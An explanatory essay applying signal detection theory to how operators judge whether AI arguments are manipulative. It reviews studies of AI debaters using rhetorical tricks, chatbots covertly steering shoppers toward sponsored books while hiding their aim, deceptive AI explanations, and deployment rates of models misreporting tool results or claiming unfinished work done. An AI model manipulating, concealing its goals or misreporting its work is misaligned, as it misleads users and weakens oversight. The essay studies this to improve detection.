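# Screening AI persuasion as signal detection: thresholds, base rates and lost warnings

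## What operators screen, and the four possible outcomes

Operators are people who run, review or oversee an AI system and can act on its output. They screen AI persuasion by deciding, one argument at a time, whether to act on it or reject it as manipulation. Suppose an AI system reviews code for a payments company. The evening before a release, it tells an engineer that the new version will charge some customers twice under heavy load. Its message is fluent and confident, and urges the engineer to stop the release. The engineer has also taken a course which taught that persuasive arguments from an AI system may be manipulation.

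The message is a warning, an argument that something is wrong or that someone should change or stop a planned action. If the engineer accepts a manipulative message, it influences the release, and if the engineer rejects an honest one, a faulty product may reach customers. Safety researchers have proposed training staff to resist AI manipulation, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes teaching employees not to trust the system. This training should make the engineer more likely to reject the message, but it may not make the engineer any better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two effects.

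### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion as any influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion, an open appeal to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

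For an operator's purposes, manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, rather than by giving honest reasons. Jones and Bergen also require secrecy, but this definition does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as standard examples of manipulation, and their targets can hardly miss them. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery or as pressure, and a minority doubt that any single definition will cover all the cases.

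The line between rational and manipulative persuasion is most blurred where technical warnings tend to fall. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this manipulates the patient. Similarly, in a code review, "two of 400 tests failed" and "the payment tests failed" may both be accurate, but they are not equally persuasive. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line.

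Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants. Participants in the comparison group turned over information cards instead of talking to an AI system. The researchers had chosen the cards to favour one option, and they used this group as the baseline for measuring the AI's influence. Someone else might have called the one-sided selection mild manipulation. Anyone who builds a test for operators has to make similar judgements when labelling the arguments, and the operators' scores will depend partly on those judgements.

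Language models sometimes invent a source or a log entry, an error known as hallucination. These false statements are also hard to classify because they have no aim behind them. Jones and Bergen use "deception" broadly enough to include them, since they leave people with false beliefs, while Akbulut and colleagues reserve "manipulation" for deliberate subversion of a person's reasoning. The narrower usage suits screening better, because someone trained to spot manipulation looks for slant or pressure, and a hallucination may have neither. Hallucination belongs with honest error, even though it can do as much damage as manipulation.

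### Honesty and truth

The engineer has to judge whether the argument is manipulative and whether the fault exists. Screening tends to merge these questions, because the course taught the engineer to judge the argument, while the release depends on whether the fault exists. The fault may be real even if the argument is manipulative, and may not exist even if the argument isn't.

| | The fault exists | The fault does not exist |
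|---|---|---|
| **Honest argument** | The message cites a failed test and the log lines that record the double charge. | The message cites a failed test, but the test ran on outdated data. It sets out every step of the reasoning, and the conclusion is wrong. |
| **Manipulative argument** | The double charge is real, but the message adds a made-up legal deadline and hints that colleagues will blame the engineer personally. | The message presents one harmless irregularity as a disaster and leaves out the repeat tests that passed. |

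Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction between the harm in a manipulative process and the harm in its outcome. They argue that the process always does some harm, because it fails to respect a person's own deliberation. The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change in belief or behaviour goes against the person's interests. In their data, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed what people believed or did.

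If a message is manipulative, that is weak evidence that its conclusion is false. A source with good reasons can usually just give them, so manipulation suggests that the reasons are missing. But in the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Irving considers using guilt, charm and exaggeration after offering reasons has failed, and nothing in the example implies that his reasons were bad. People also often exaggerate real dangers. Inferring that an honest message is true is no safer, because an honest source can have bad data or make mistakes in reasoning.

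### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory comes from engineering. According to Acoustics Today (2021), it began in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal detectors and Wilson Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) used the theory to study how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets set out the mature theory in a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and psychologists have since applied it to memory tests, medical diagnosis, jury decisions and lie detection.

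One idea in signal detection theory dates to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that sensations vary at random even when the thing sensed stays the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with weights of 20 and 18 grams. Someone who compares them repeatedly will sometimes say the lighter one is heavier because it really did feel heavier that time, not because they were guessing.

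Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a person looking down a foggy street and trying to tell whether someone is approaching. The theory assumes that the brain combines the evidence, such as footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume, into a single number. The number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies with the fog and with the observer's nervous system. The observer answers "yes" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off.

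For an operator, the number measures how manipulative an argument looks. Urgency, flattery, a missing source or a claim that nobody could check might raise it, and a reproducible test result might lower it. The theory draws the values for honest arguments as a bell curve and the values for manipulative arguments as another bell curve further up the same scale. The curves overlap because some honest warnings are urgent and badly sourced, and some manipulative messages are calm and full of citations.

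The suspicion threshold is how manipulative an argument must look before the operator rejects it. With a lower threshold, the operator rejects more arguments, whether or not they are manipulative. Since an argument can be manipulative or not, and the operator can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The operator rejects the argument | The operator accepts the argument |
|---|---|---|
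| **Manipulative argument** | Hit | Miss |
| **Honest argument** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Textbooks call the bottom-right cell a "correct rejection" because the observer correctly says there is no signal. The term would be confusing here, because an operator in that cell accepts the argument.

None of the four names depends on whether the message's conclusion is true. Rejecting the message with the invented deadline is a hit, even though customers still pay twice. Accepting the honest message that rests on outdated data is a correct acceptance, even though the company delays a sound release for nothing. Rejecting it would be a false alarm that happened to do no harm. A false alarm does harm when the rejected argument was a correct warning, as when the engineer rejects an honest message about a real fault. This is called a lost warning.

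### Measuring discrimination and bias

An operator's record is described by its hit rate, H, which is the share of manipulative arguments it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of honest arguments it rejects. In signal detection theory, these rates give separate measures of how well the operator tells the two kinds of argument apart and how readily it rejects arguments.

The conversion uses z-scores. A proportion's z-score is how many standard deviations above the mean a point on a bell curve must be to have that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

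Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The bias measure c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means that manipulative and honest arguments look the same to the operator, who can do no better than guess. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint. The operator leans towards rejecting arguments when c is negative, because the threshold is lower, and towards accepting them when c is positive. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

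Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a pair of rates that suits a rather suspicious operator: H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085. Out of 1,000 manipulative arguments this operator would reject about 933, and out of 1,000 honest ones about 309. The z-scores are 1.5 and −0.5. So

d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

c = −(1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5

The two curves are two standard deviations apart, and the threshold sits half a standard deviation below their midpoint.

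The hit rate alone could not have revealed this. If a training course ends with a quiz made up entirely of manipulative messages, a participant who has learned to recognise manipulation may reject them all, but so will one who has decided to reject everything. The quiz has to include honest messages as well to distinguish the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about memory tests that show people only faces they have seen before, and describes the mistake as still surprisingly common in published research.

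Overall accuracy can mislead even when the quiz includes both kinds of item. The encyclopedia compares two hypothetical people who each judge equal numbers of both. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and gets 84% of the answers right. The other has rates of 98% and 50%, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their scores differ only because their thresholds do. People can also have similar accuracy but different thresholds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, reports similar accuracy under different interface designs, although designs built around recommendations led people to demand less evidence. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this shift.

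If someone rejects all 20 manipulative examples in a short quiz, H equals 1, and the z-score of 1 is infinite. The most common remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov use in their own example, is to subtract half a case, so H becomes 19.5 out of 20, or 0.975. They note that it may work better to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of examples of each kind before calculating the rates.

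### The ROC curve

If the operator with a d′ of 2 becomes more or less suspicious but no better at telling the arguments apart, the bell curves stay where they are and only the threshold moves. The two rates change with it.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the honest average | c | Manipulative arguments rejected | Honest arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
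| 1.5 | +0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 0 | −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The name reflects the theory's roots in radar, from which Swets borrowed the idea, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. An operator whose discrimination is fixed can achieve only the combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate on the curve, and chooses among them by setting the threshold.

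As an operator lowers the threshold, it rejects more honest arguments for each additional manipulative one it catches. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 catches another 15 in every 100 manipulative arguments but also rejects another 9 in every 100 honest ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 catches only 4 more manipulative arguments per 100 and rejects 19 more honest ones per 100. Because these figures are shares of each kind of argument, the number of mistakes in a working week also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI arguments reaching the operator that are manipulative. The best threshold depends on the base rate too.

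Weaker discrimination lowers the curve. An operator with a d′ of 1 who wants to reject 93.3% of manipulative arguments must also reject 69.1% of honest ones, compared with 30.9% at a d′ of 2. At a d′ of 0 the curve is a straight diagonal, and the operator always rejects the same share of honest arguments as manipulative ones.

The area under the curve measures discrimination independently of any threshold. It equals the chance that an operator shown one manipulative and one honest argument side by side will pick out the manipulative one. With bell curves of equal spread, that chance is 92% at a d′ of 2, 76% at a d′ of 1 and 50% at a d′ of 0.

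Training can therefore raise an operator's hit rate in two ways. It can increase d′, which lifts the whole curve and allows more hits without extra false alarms. It can also produce blanket distrust, a lower suspicion threshold without better discrimination, which moves the operator along the old curve. A company that counts only the manipulative messages its staff caught cannot tell which change the training produced.

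### What the framing assumes

The account rests on some simplifications, and operators may not fit all of them.

The signal-detection model assumes a single scale of evidence. But an engineer who doubts that the fault exists may find the message more manipulative for that reason alone, so a judgment about truth would affect a scale meant to measure honesty. The threshold may also vary with the content of the argument. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe myside bias, a well-documented tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs more readily than information that doesn't. A warning contradicts somebody's plan almost by definition. If operators show the same bias, they will apply a lower suspicion threshold to "stop the release" than to "all clear", and a single value of c will average the two thresholds.

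The formula for d′ also assumes that the bell curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this assumption is particularly suspect and that researchers cannot test it with yes-or-no answers. Manipulative arguments could easily have the wider spread, since they run from crude flattery to careful omission. Suppose their curve is one and a half times as wide as the honest one, and its average is two of the honest curve's standard deviations higher. A threshold at 1.0 then gives a calculated d′ of 1.67, and a threshold at 0 gives 1.33, although the curves have not moved. A course that only made people more suspicious, and so lowered their threshold, would appear to have damaged their discrimination. Researchers can avoid this error by having operators rate each argument, say from 1 for "certainly honest" to 6 for "certainly manipulative". Each step on the scale serves as a separate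 threshold, so the ratings give several points on the ROC curve, and researchers can measure the area under it without assuming equal widths.

The basic model allows only two responses, accept or reject. It describes the moment of judgement reasonably well but leaves out anything the operator might do first to gather more evidence. The engineer, for example, could also rerun the test, ask a colleague or postpone the release by an hour.

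### Reading studies that use the opposite coding

Either class in a two-way classification can be treated as the signal, and researchers choose differently. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and treat the error as the signal. Lie-detection research likewise treats the lie as the signal. Both choices fit an operator who looks for manipulation.

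Research on fake news mostly reverses this coding and treats real stories as the signal. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, counts judging a real story to be real as a hit and judging a fake story to be real as a false alarm. A "conservative" reader in this coding is slow to call anything real, which corresponds to a low suspicion threshold on a scale of apparent manipulativeness. Similarly, a high "acceptance threshold" in the work of Gawronski and colleagues means that a person rejects a lot. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar coding for cases where a person at first disagrees with an AI recommendation. Switching to accept correct advice is a hit, and switching to accept incorrect advice is a false alarm.

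When the bell curves have equal width, swapping which category counts as the signal leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. The suspicious operator who rejected 93.3% of manipulative arguments and 30.9% of honest ones had a c of −0.5, which textbooks call a liberal bias. Under the fake-news coding, the same operator accepts 69.1% of honest arguments and 6.7% of manipulative ones, and has a c of +0.5, which counts as conservative. The two tasks still differ after the swap, because fake-news studies sort claims by whether they are true, while an operator who screens for manipulation sorts arguments by whether they are honest.

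## How well people tell manipulative arguments from honest ones

Most people's d′ is far below the 2 used in the worked examples above. Two large experiments in 2026 asked people whether they had noticed slant or steering by an AI system, and unless labels revealed it, their d′ was below 0.5. The lower result comes from a study of debates between AI systems.

### Debates with one slanted side

Some safety researchers hope to supervise AI systems through debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, each attacks the other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one debater uses rhetoric that exploits weaknesses in the judge's reasoning. The debates were based on four detective stories with known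 culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides argued from the same story and were told not to invent facts.

A debater could manipulate in four ways: by returning repeatedly to the facts from its opening speech (anchoring), padding its case with extra words and an additional reason, using legal or forensic jargon, or relying on a fallacy such as a false dilemma. For each technique, the manipulative debater accused the culprit in half of the debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. There were 68 debates in total, including four without manipulation for comparison. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

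Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the debater who used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often participants chose the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative (66.9%) and when the opponent was (49.7%). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and none was statistically significant on its own.

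After the verdict, participants rated how noticeable any biased debating had been. The questionnaire explained that arguing for one side did not count as bias. Of the 297 people who had read a manipulated debate, 164 reported bias. So did 35 of the 72 who had read a plain one. If reporting bias counts as raising the alarm, the hit rate is 0.552 and the false-alarm rate is 0.486:

d′ = z(0.552) − z(0.486) = 0.131 − (−0.035) ≈ 0.17

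The two bell curves are about a sixth of a standard deviation apart. Someone with this d′ who saw a manipulated debate and a plain one side by side would pick out the manipulated one about 55% of the time. To reject 93.3% of manipulative arguments, an operator with this d′ would also have to reject about 91% of honest ones, compared with 30.9% at a d′ of 2.

The estimate is rough because so few people read a plain debate. A 95% interval for d′ runs from about −0.16 to 0.49, so participants may have been unable to tell the debates apart at all. Jargon was the hardest technique to notice. Participants reported bias in 49.3% of the debates that contained it, almost exactly the false-alarm rate. Padding was the easiest, at 61.1%, which gives a d′ of 0.32.

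The study's design makes it hard to apply the figure to operators. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict so that participants would not look for it. An operator who has taken a course on manipulation would look for it from the start, and might discriminate better or might only raise more alarms. The plain debates were also not perfectly honest, since one side always argued for a false conclusion, so some of the 35 false alarms may have been reasonable.

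The researchers also tested every manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A rhetorical trick chosen without this filter would therefore probably shift verdicts by less than 8.6 points. Its effect on d′ is harder to guess, because the filter selected debates for their influence on the judges, not for how hard the manipulation was to detect.

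### Steering shoppers

People in the debates knew that both sides wanted to win, but shoppers who consult an assistant have less reason to expect it to serve someone else's interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a title from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other groups chatted with one of five leading models of early 2026. In one of these groups, the model showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

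Sponsored books made up 22.4% of choices in the search group, 26.8% in the neutral chat group and 61.2% in the persuasion group. Yet only 22.3% of the persuasion group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias or steering. In the groups without persuasion, 10.7% of the neutral chat users and 11.7% of the search users said the same. With the neutral chat as the comparison,

d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.48

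The d′ is 0.43 with the search group as the comparison. When the model was also told to hide its persuasive aim, 14.6% of people noticed, which gives a d′ of 0.19 with the neutral chat as the comparison. The model still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

These false alarms were not entirely false, because both comparison groups saw sponsored books at the top of the list. Participants who reported bias also named the books they thought the system had favoured. In the search group, 24.4% of the named books were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the neutral chat group, 37.6% were sponsored, so some of those participants had probably noticed the ordering. A comparison group whose list did not put sponsored books first would probably have raised fewer alarms, and d′ would then be somewhat higher than 0.48.

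In the persuasion group, the same figure was 80.1%. People who noticed the steering usually knew which books the model was promoting, but more than three-quarters never noticed it. The form it took may be one reason. The model praised sponsored books almost without exception, but the techniques most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. These are correlations, since the model chose its own tactics in each conversation. If they reflect a real effect, much of the manipulation consisted of what the model left out. An operator reading a single warning would find such omissions even harder to notice, because there would be no other descriptions to compare it with.

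Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. In this group, 39.9% reported steering. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10.7%, d′ would have doubled to about 0.99. But no group received the warning without the persuasion, so some of the increase in reports may have come from participants being more ready to suspect any chatbot.

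### Honest and deceptive advisers

Other experiments give people honest or misleading AI advisers and measure what they then believe or choose. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3, an early language model, to write explanations of why news headlines were true or false. Half of the explanations were honest, and the other half argued that a true headline was false or that a false one was true. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating.

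Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The effect of deception was larger for true headlines than for false ones. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added 0.32 points to the rise and 0.72 to the fall.

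Manipulation can therefore suppress a correct alarm as well as raise a false one. Suppose a test at the payments company detects the double charge, and an AI assistant explains it away as a quirk of the test environment. If the explanation is manipulative and an engineer accepts it, the engineer has made a miss, and customers pay twice, just as they would after a lost warning.

Danry and colleagues did not ask participants which explanations were deceptive, so d′ cannot be calculated from their results. The results do suggest that participants were somewhat sensitive to bad reasoning. They were less inclined to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the AI system's verdict. Bad logic did not similarly protect true headlines from being disbelieved.

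*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral assistant with two manipulative ones in a trial with 233 participants. One manipulative assistant had only a hidden goal, and the other also had a list of psychological tactics. Participants chose between products or between ways of coping with an emotional problem. Some mentioned hidden motives without being asked about them. In the product scenarios, nobody suspected the neutral assistant, while 13.2% suspected the one with only a hidden goal and 28.9% suspected the one that also had tactics.

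With about 39 people in each group and the half-case correction for the zero, these rates give d′ values of roughly 1.2 and 1.7. These are far higher than the results for debates and shopping, but a single suspicious comment about the neutral assistant would have reduced them to about 0.7 and 1.2. In the emotional scenarios, suspicion ranged from 2.5% for the neutral assistant to 9.7% for the one with tactics, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

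The tactics made the assistant easier to suspect but no more harmful. Participants moved to a harmful product in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with about a third with the neutral one (the paper gives this last figure as both 28.3% and 35.8%). Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the number of manipulative cues is a poor guide to their effect. An operator who watches for recognisable tactics may catch the obvious manipulators but miss others that are just as harmful.

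People do much better when they can compare an argument with what they already know. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz followed the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for correct answers, and less than half the time when it argued for wrong ones. Counting each refusal as a rejection, they rejected 11.4% of honest arguments and more than 50% of deceptive ones, which puts d′ above 1.2. But many of them would have picked the right answer without a persuader, so the figure combines knowledge of the subject with skill at judging arguments. Operators also know a good deal about their own systems, but a warning is most valuable when it contains something they don't know.

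### Lie detection and the habit of belief

The low scores in the debates and the bookshop are consistent with research on lie detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged, without training or special aids, whether someone was lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies. These rates give a d′ of 0.20, close to the result for AI debates, and a c of +0.18, which means they leaned slightly towards belief.

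Written deception is no easier to detect. *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, even after a training session. A simple statistical classifier that used only the words in each review, ignoring their order, was right 87% of the time, so the reviews contained plenty of evidence that people could not use.

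Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) offers an explanation for the lean towards belief. According to Levine, people normally assume that a message is honest and don't consider deception until something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, odd behaviour, or a tip from someone else. Levine regards the default as sensible, because most messages are honest and people could hardly communicate if they questioned each one. However, it also means that a lie usually succeeds when nothing triggers suspicion.

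Bond and DePaulo explain the results differently. They suggest that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, while most liars feel their own lies are justified and so show little sign of strain. People could make a similar mistake with AI systems if they expect manipulation to look like crude flattery or threats.

Either account could explain why people who haven't been trained to be suspicious accept too much from an assistant that seems helpful. Shoppers in the persuasion group had a criterion (c) of +1.0, a strong bias toward accepting. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, between 76% and 87% of participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

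But people can also be too quick to reject advice, especially when it contradicts a view they already hold. *Beyond AI advice* covers ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When an AI system disagreed with a person's first judgement, people rejected its answer in 66% of cases where it was right and 80% of cases where it was wrong. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a similar tendency in its title. In that experiment, participants saw an AI system classify statements as truthful or deceptive with varying degrees of confidence.

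| Task | Alarm or rejection when warranted | Alarm or rejection when unwarranted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | +0.18 |
| Noticing bias in AI debates (Liu and colleagues) | 55% | 49% | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Noticing an AI sales pitch (Salvi and colleagues) | 22% | 11% | 0.48 | +1.00 |
| Noticing a concealed AI sales pitch (Salvi and colleagues) | 15% | 11% | 0.19 | +1.15 |
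| Rejecting AI advice that contradicts one's own judgement (*Beyond AI advice*) | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |

The tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The last row, for instance, concerns wrong advice rather than manipulative advice. Still, discrimination is poor in every row, while the threshold varies from one extreme to the other. The last row is the closest match to a warning that contradicts the engineer's release plan. In that task, people rejected two-thirds of the correct advice, although they had not been trained to be distrustful.

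### Experts and lay people

None of these experiments tested professional operators on manipulation by an AI system, so the evidence on expertise is indirect. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their experience of judging debates, taking part in them and solving detective puzzles, and about their familiarity with the technique used in the debate they had read. Neither the experience nor the familiarity protected them. Participants who called themselves very familiar with detective stories found the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

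In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. High scores on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. But self-ratings are a weak measure of expertise, and these results may reflect overconfidence more than knowledge.

*Beyond AI advice* has better evidence, because some of its datasets come from dermatologists and from doctors with at least five years' colonoscopy experience. It also groups people by how accurate they were without AI help. The strong performers ended up with more correct answers, but they had also started with more. They were not systematically better than weak performers at telling good AI advice from bad, and their thresholds did not differ systematically either. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that people who deal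 with liars professionally, such as police officers, were no better than anyone else at detecting lies.

Attention to the facts may help people find the truth without helping them resist manipulation. In the debate study, participants who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though much of the gap came from one story in which a physical clue settled the case. Those who relied on physical evidence were no less likely than the others to side with the manipulative debater, which they did in 31 of 45 cases.

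### Noticing and resisting

People can notice manipulation and still go along with it. In the debate study, 62.8% of the people who reported bias in a manipulated debate sided with the manipulative debater, compared with 53.4% of those who reported none. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that noticing bias helped. Correctly identifying the manipulative debater seemed to matter more. Of the 88 people who did so, 47.7% sided with that debater, compared with 63.2% of everyone else.

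This may not mean that recognising manipulation helps people resist it. Participants gave their verdict first, and someone who had just voted against a debater may have been more inclined to call that debater biased. The 88 also found the culprit about as often as the others did, 52.3% of the time compared with 51.2%. Since the manipulative side was right in half of the debates, people who turned against it rejected true conclusions as well as false ones.

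In the bookshop, warnings and labels also affected what people noticed more than what they chose. They raised the share of people who noticed steering by 17.6 percentage points, but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers later told participants about the sponsorship and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In the persuasion group, the share who kept the book fell only from 37.6% to 32.4%, though some of those who kept it may have liked it.

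People can also resist manipulation they don't notice, because they disagree with the conclusion or know the right answer, as many of the quiz takers probably did. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of alerts about manipulative messages, therefore records how often people flag a message separately from how often they comply with it.

A model of screening should count what operators do, so an engineer who feels uneasy about a manipulative message but acts on it anyway counts as a miss. The debate results look worse when counted this way. Participants sided with the manipulative debater in 174 of 297 debates and rejected it in only 41%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This corresponds to a d′ of about −0.3, meaning the manipulative arguments looked more acceptable than the honest ones next to them. A developer who trained models on these verdicts would be rewarding manipulation. However,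 participants were trying to find a culprit, and people asked to screen for manipulation might do better.

The false-alarm rate also has to count actions. A course that ends by asking staff which messages seemed manipulative measures what they notice, and its hit and false-alarm rates may not match what they do at work. Records of what staff notice still help identify the cause of a failure. Operators who rarely notice manipulation need better ways to detect it, while those who notice it and comply anyway may need a rule about what to do next.

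Accepting a message can be the right decision even after noticing that it is manipulative. If a message warns of a real double charge but adds an invented legal deadline, a careful engineer would ignore the deadline, check the fault and stop the release, although this would count as a miss in the model.

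## How often AI arguments are manipulative

Someone who has just rejected a message wants to know how likely it was to be manipulative. The hit rate is the chance of rejecting a message if it is manipulative. These two probabilities can differ greatly, mostly because of the base rate.

### What a rejection is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects the two. If b is the base rate, then

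share of rejections that are right = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

The numerator is the share of all arguments that are manipulative and that the operator rejects. The denominator adds the share that are honest and that the operator rejects. When b is small, nearly every argument is honest, so even with a modest false-alarm rate the operator rejects far more honest arguments than manipulative ones.

An operator who rejects 70% of manipulative arguments and 31% of honest ones has a d′ of about 1 and a threshold close to the midpoint between the two curves. That d′ is higher than people achieved in the debate and bookshop experiments.

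| Base rate | Rejections that are right | Honest arguments rejected for each manipulative one rejected | Accepted arguments that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 442 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 2% | 44 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| 50% | 69% | 0.4 | 30% |

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 arguments include 100 manipulative ones and 9,900 honest ones. The operator rejects 70 of the manipulative ones and 3,069 of the honest ones, so only 2.2% of the 3,139 rejections are correct. The other 30 manipulative arguments are among the 6,861 that the operator accepts. Screening therefore reduces the share of manipulative arguments from 1% of those that arrive to 0.44% of those the operator acts on, but it also rejects nearly a third of the honest arguments.

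The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the operator judges a message, the odds that it is manipulative are 1 to 99. A rejection multiplies those odds by H/F, which is 0.70/0.31 or about 2.26, raising them to roughly 1 to 44. The multiplier is the same at every base rate, so a rejection by this operator is always weak evidence. The base rate has to exceed about 31% before most rejections are right. At a base rate of 1%, an operator with the same hit rate would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.7% to reach that point, which requires a d′ of about 3.

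### Rates in ordinary use

The published figures measure behaviours that overlap with manipulation but are not the same as it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used AI graders to label replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model in March 2026. For the type of deception reported here, the graders could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. This category should exclude most hallucinations, because a model that hallucinates does not usually write down that its claim is false.

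The model claimed to have finished work it had not done in 259 replies per 100,000, presented uncertain information as certain in 247, and misstated or invented the results of a tool in 207. Some replies may fall into more than one category, so these three together cover at most about 1% of replies. Manipulation appears in the definition of only one category, encouraging users into harmful emotional dependence, which accounted for 32 replies per 100,000.

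*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. It found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed. These figures cover risk to the user whatever the cause, so they include some honest error.

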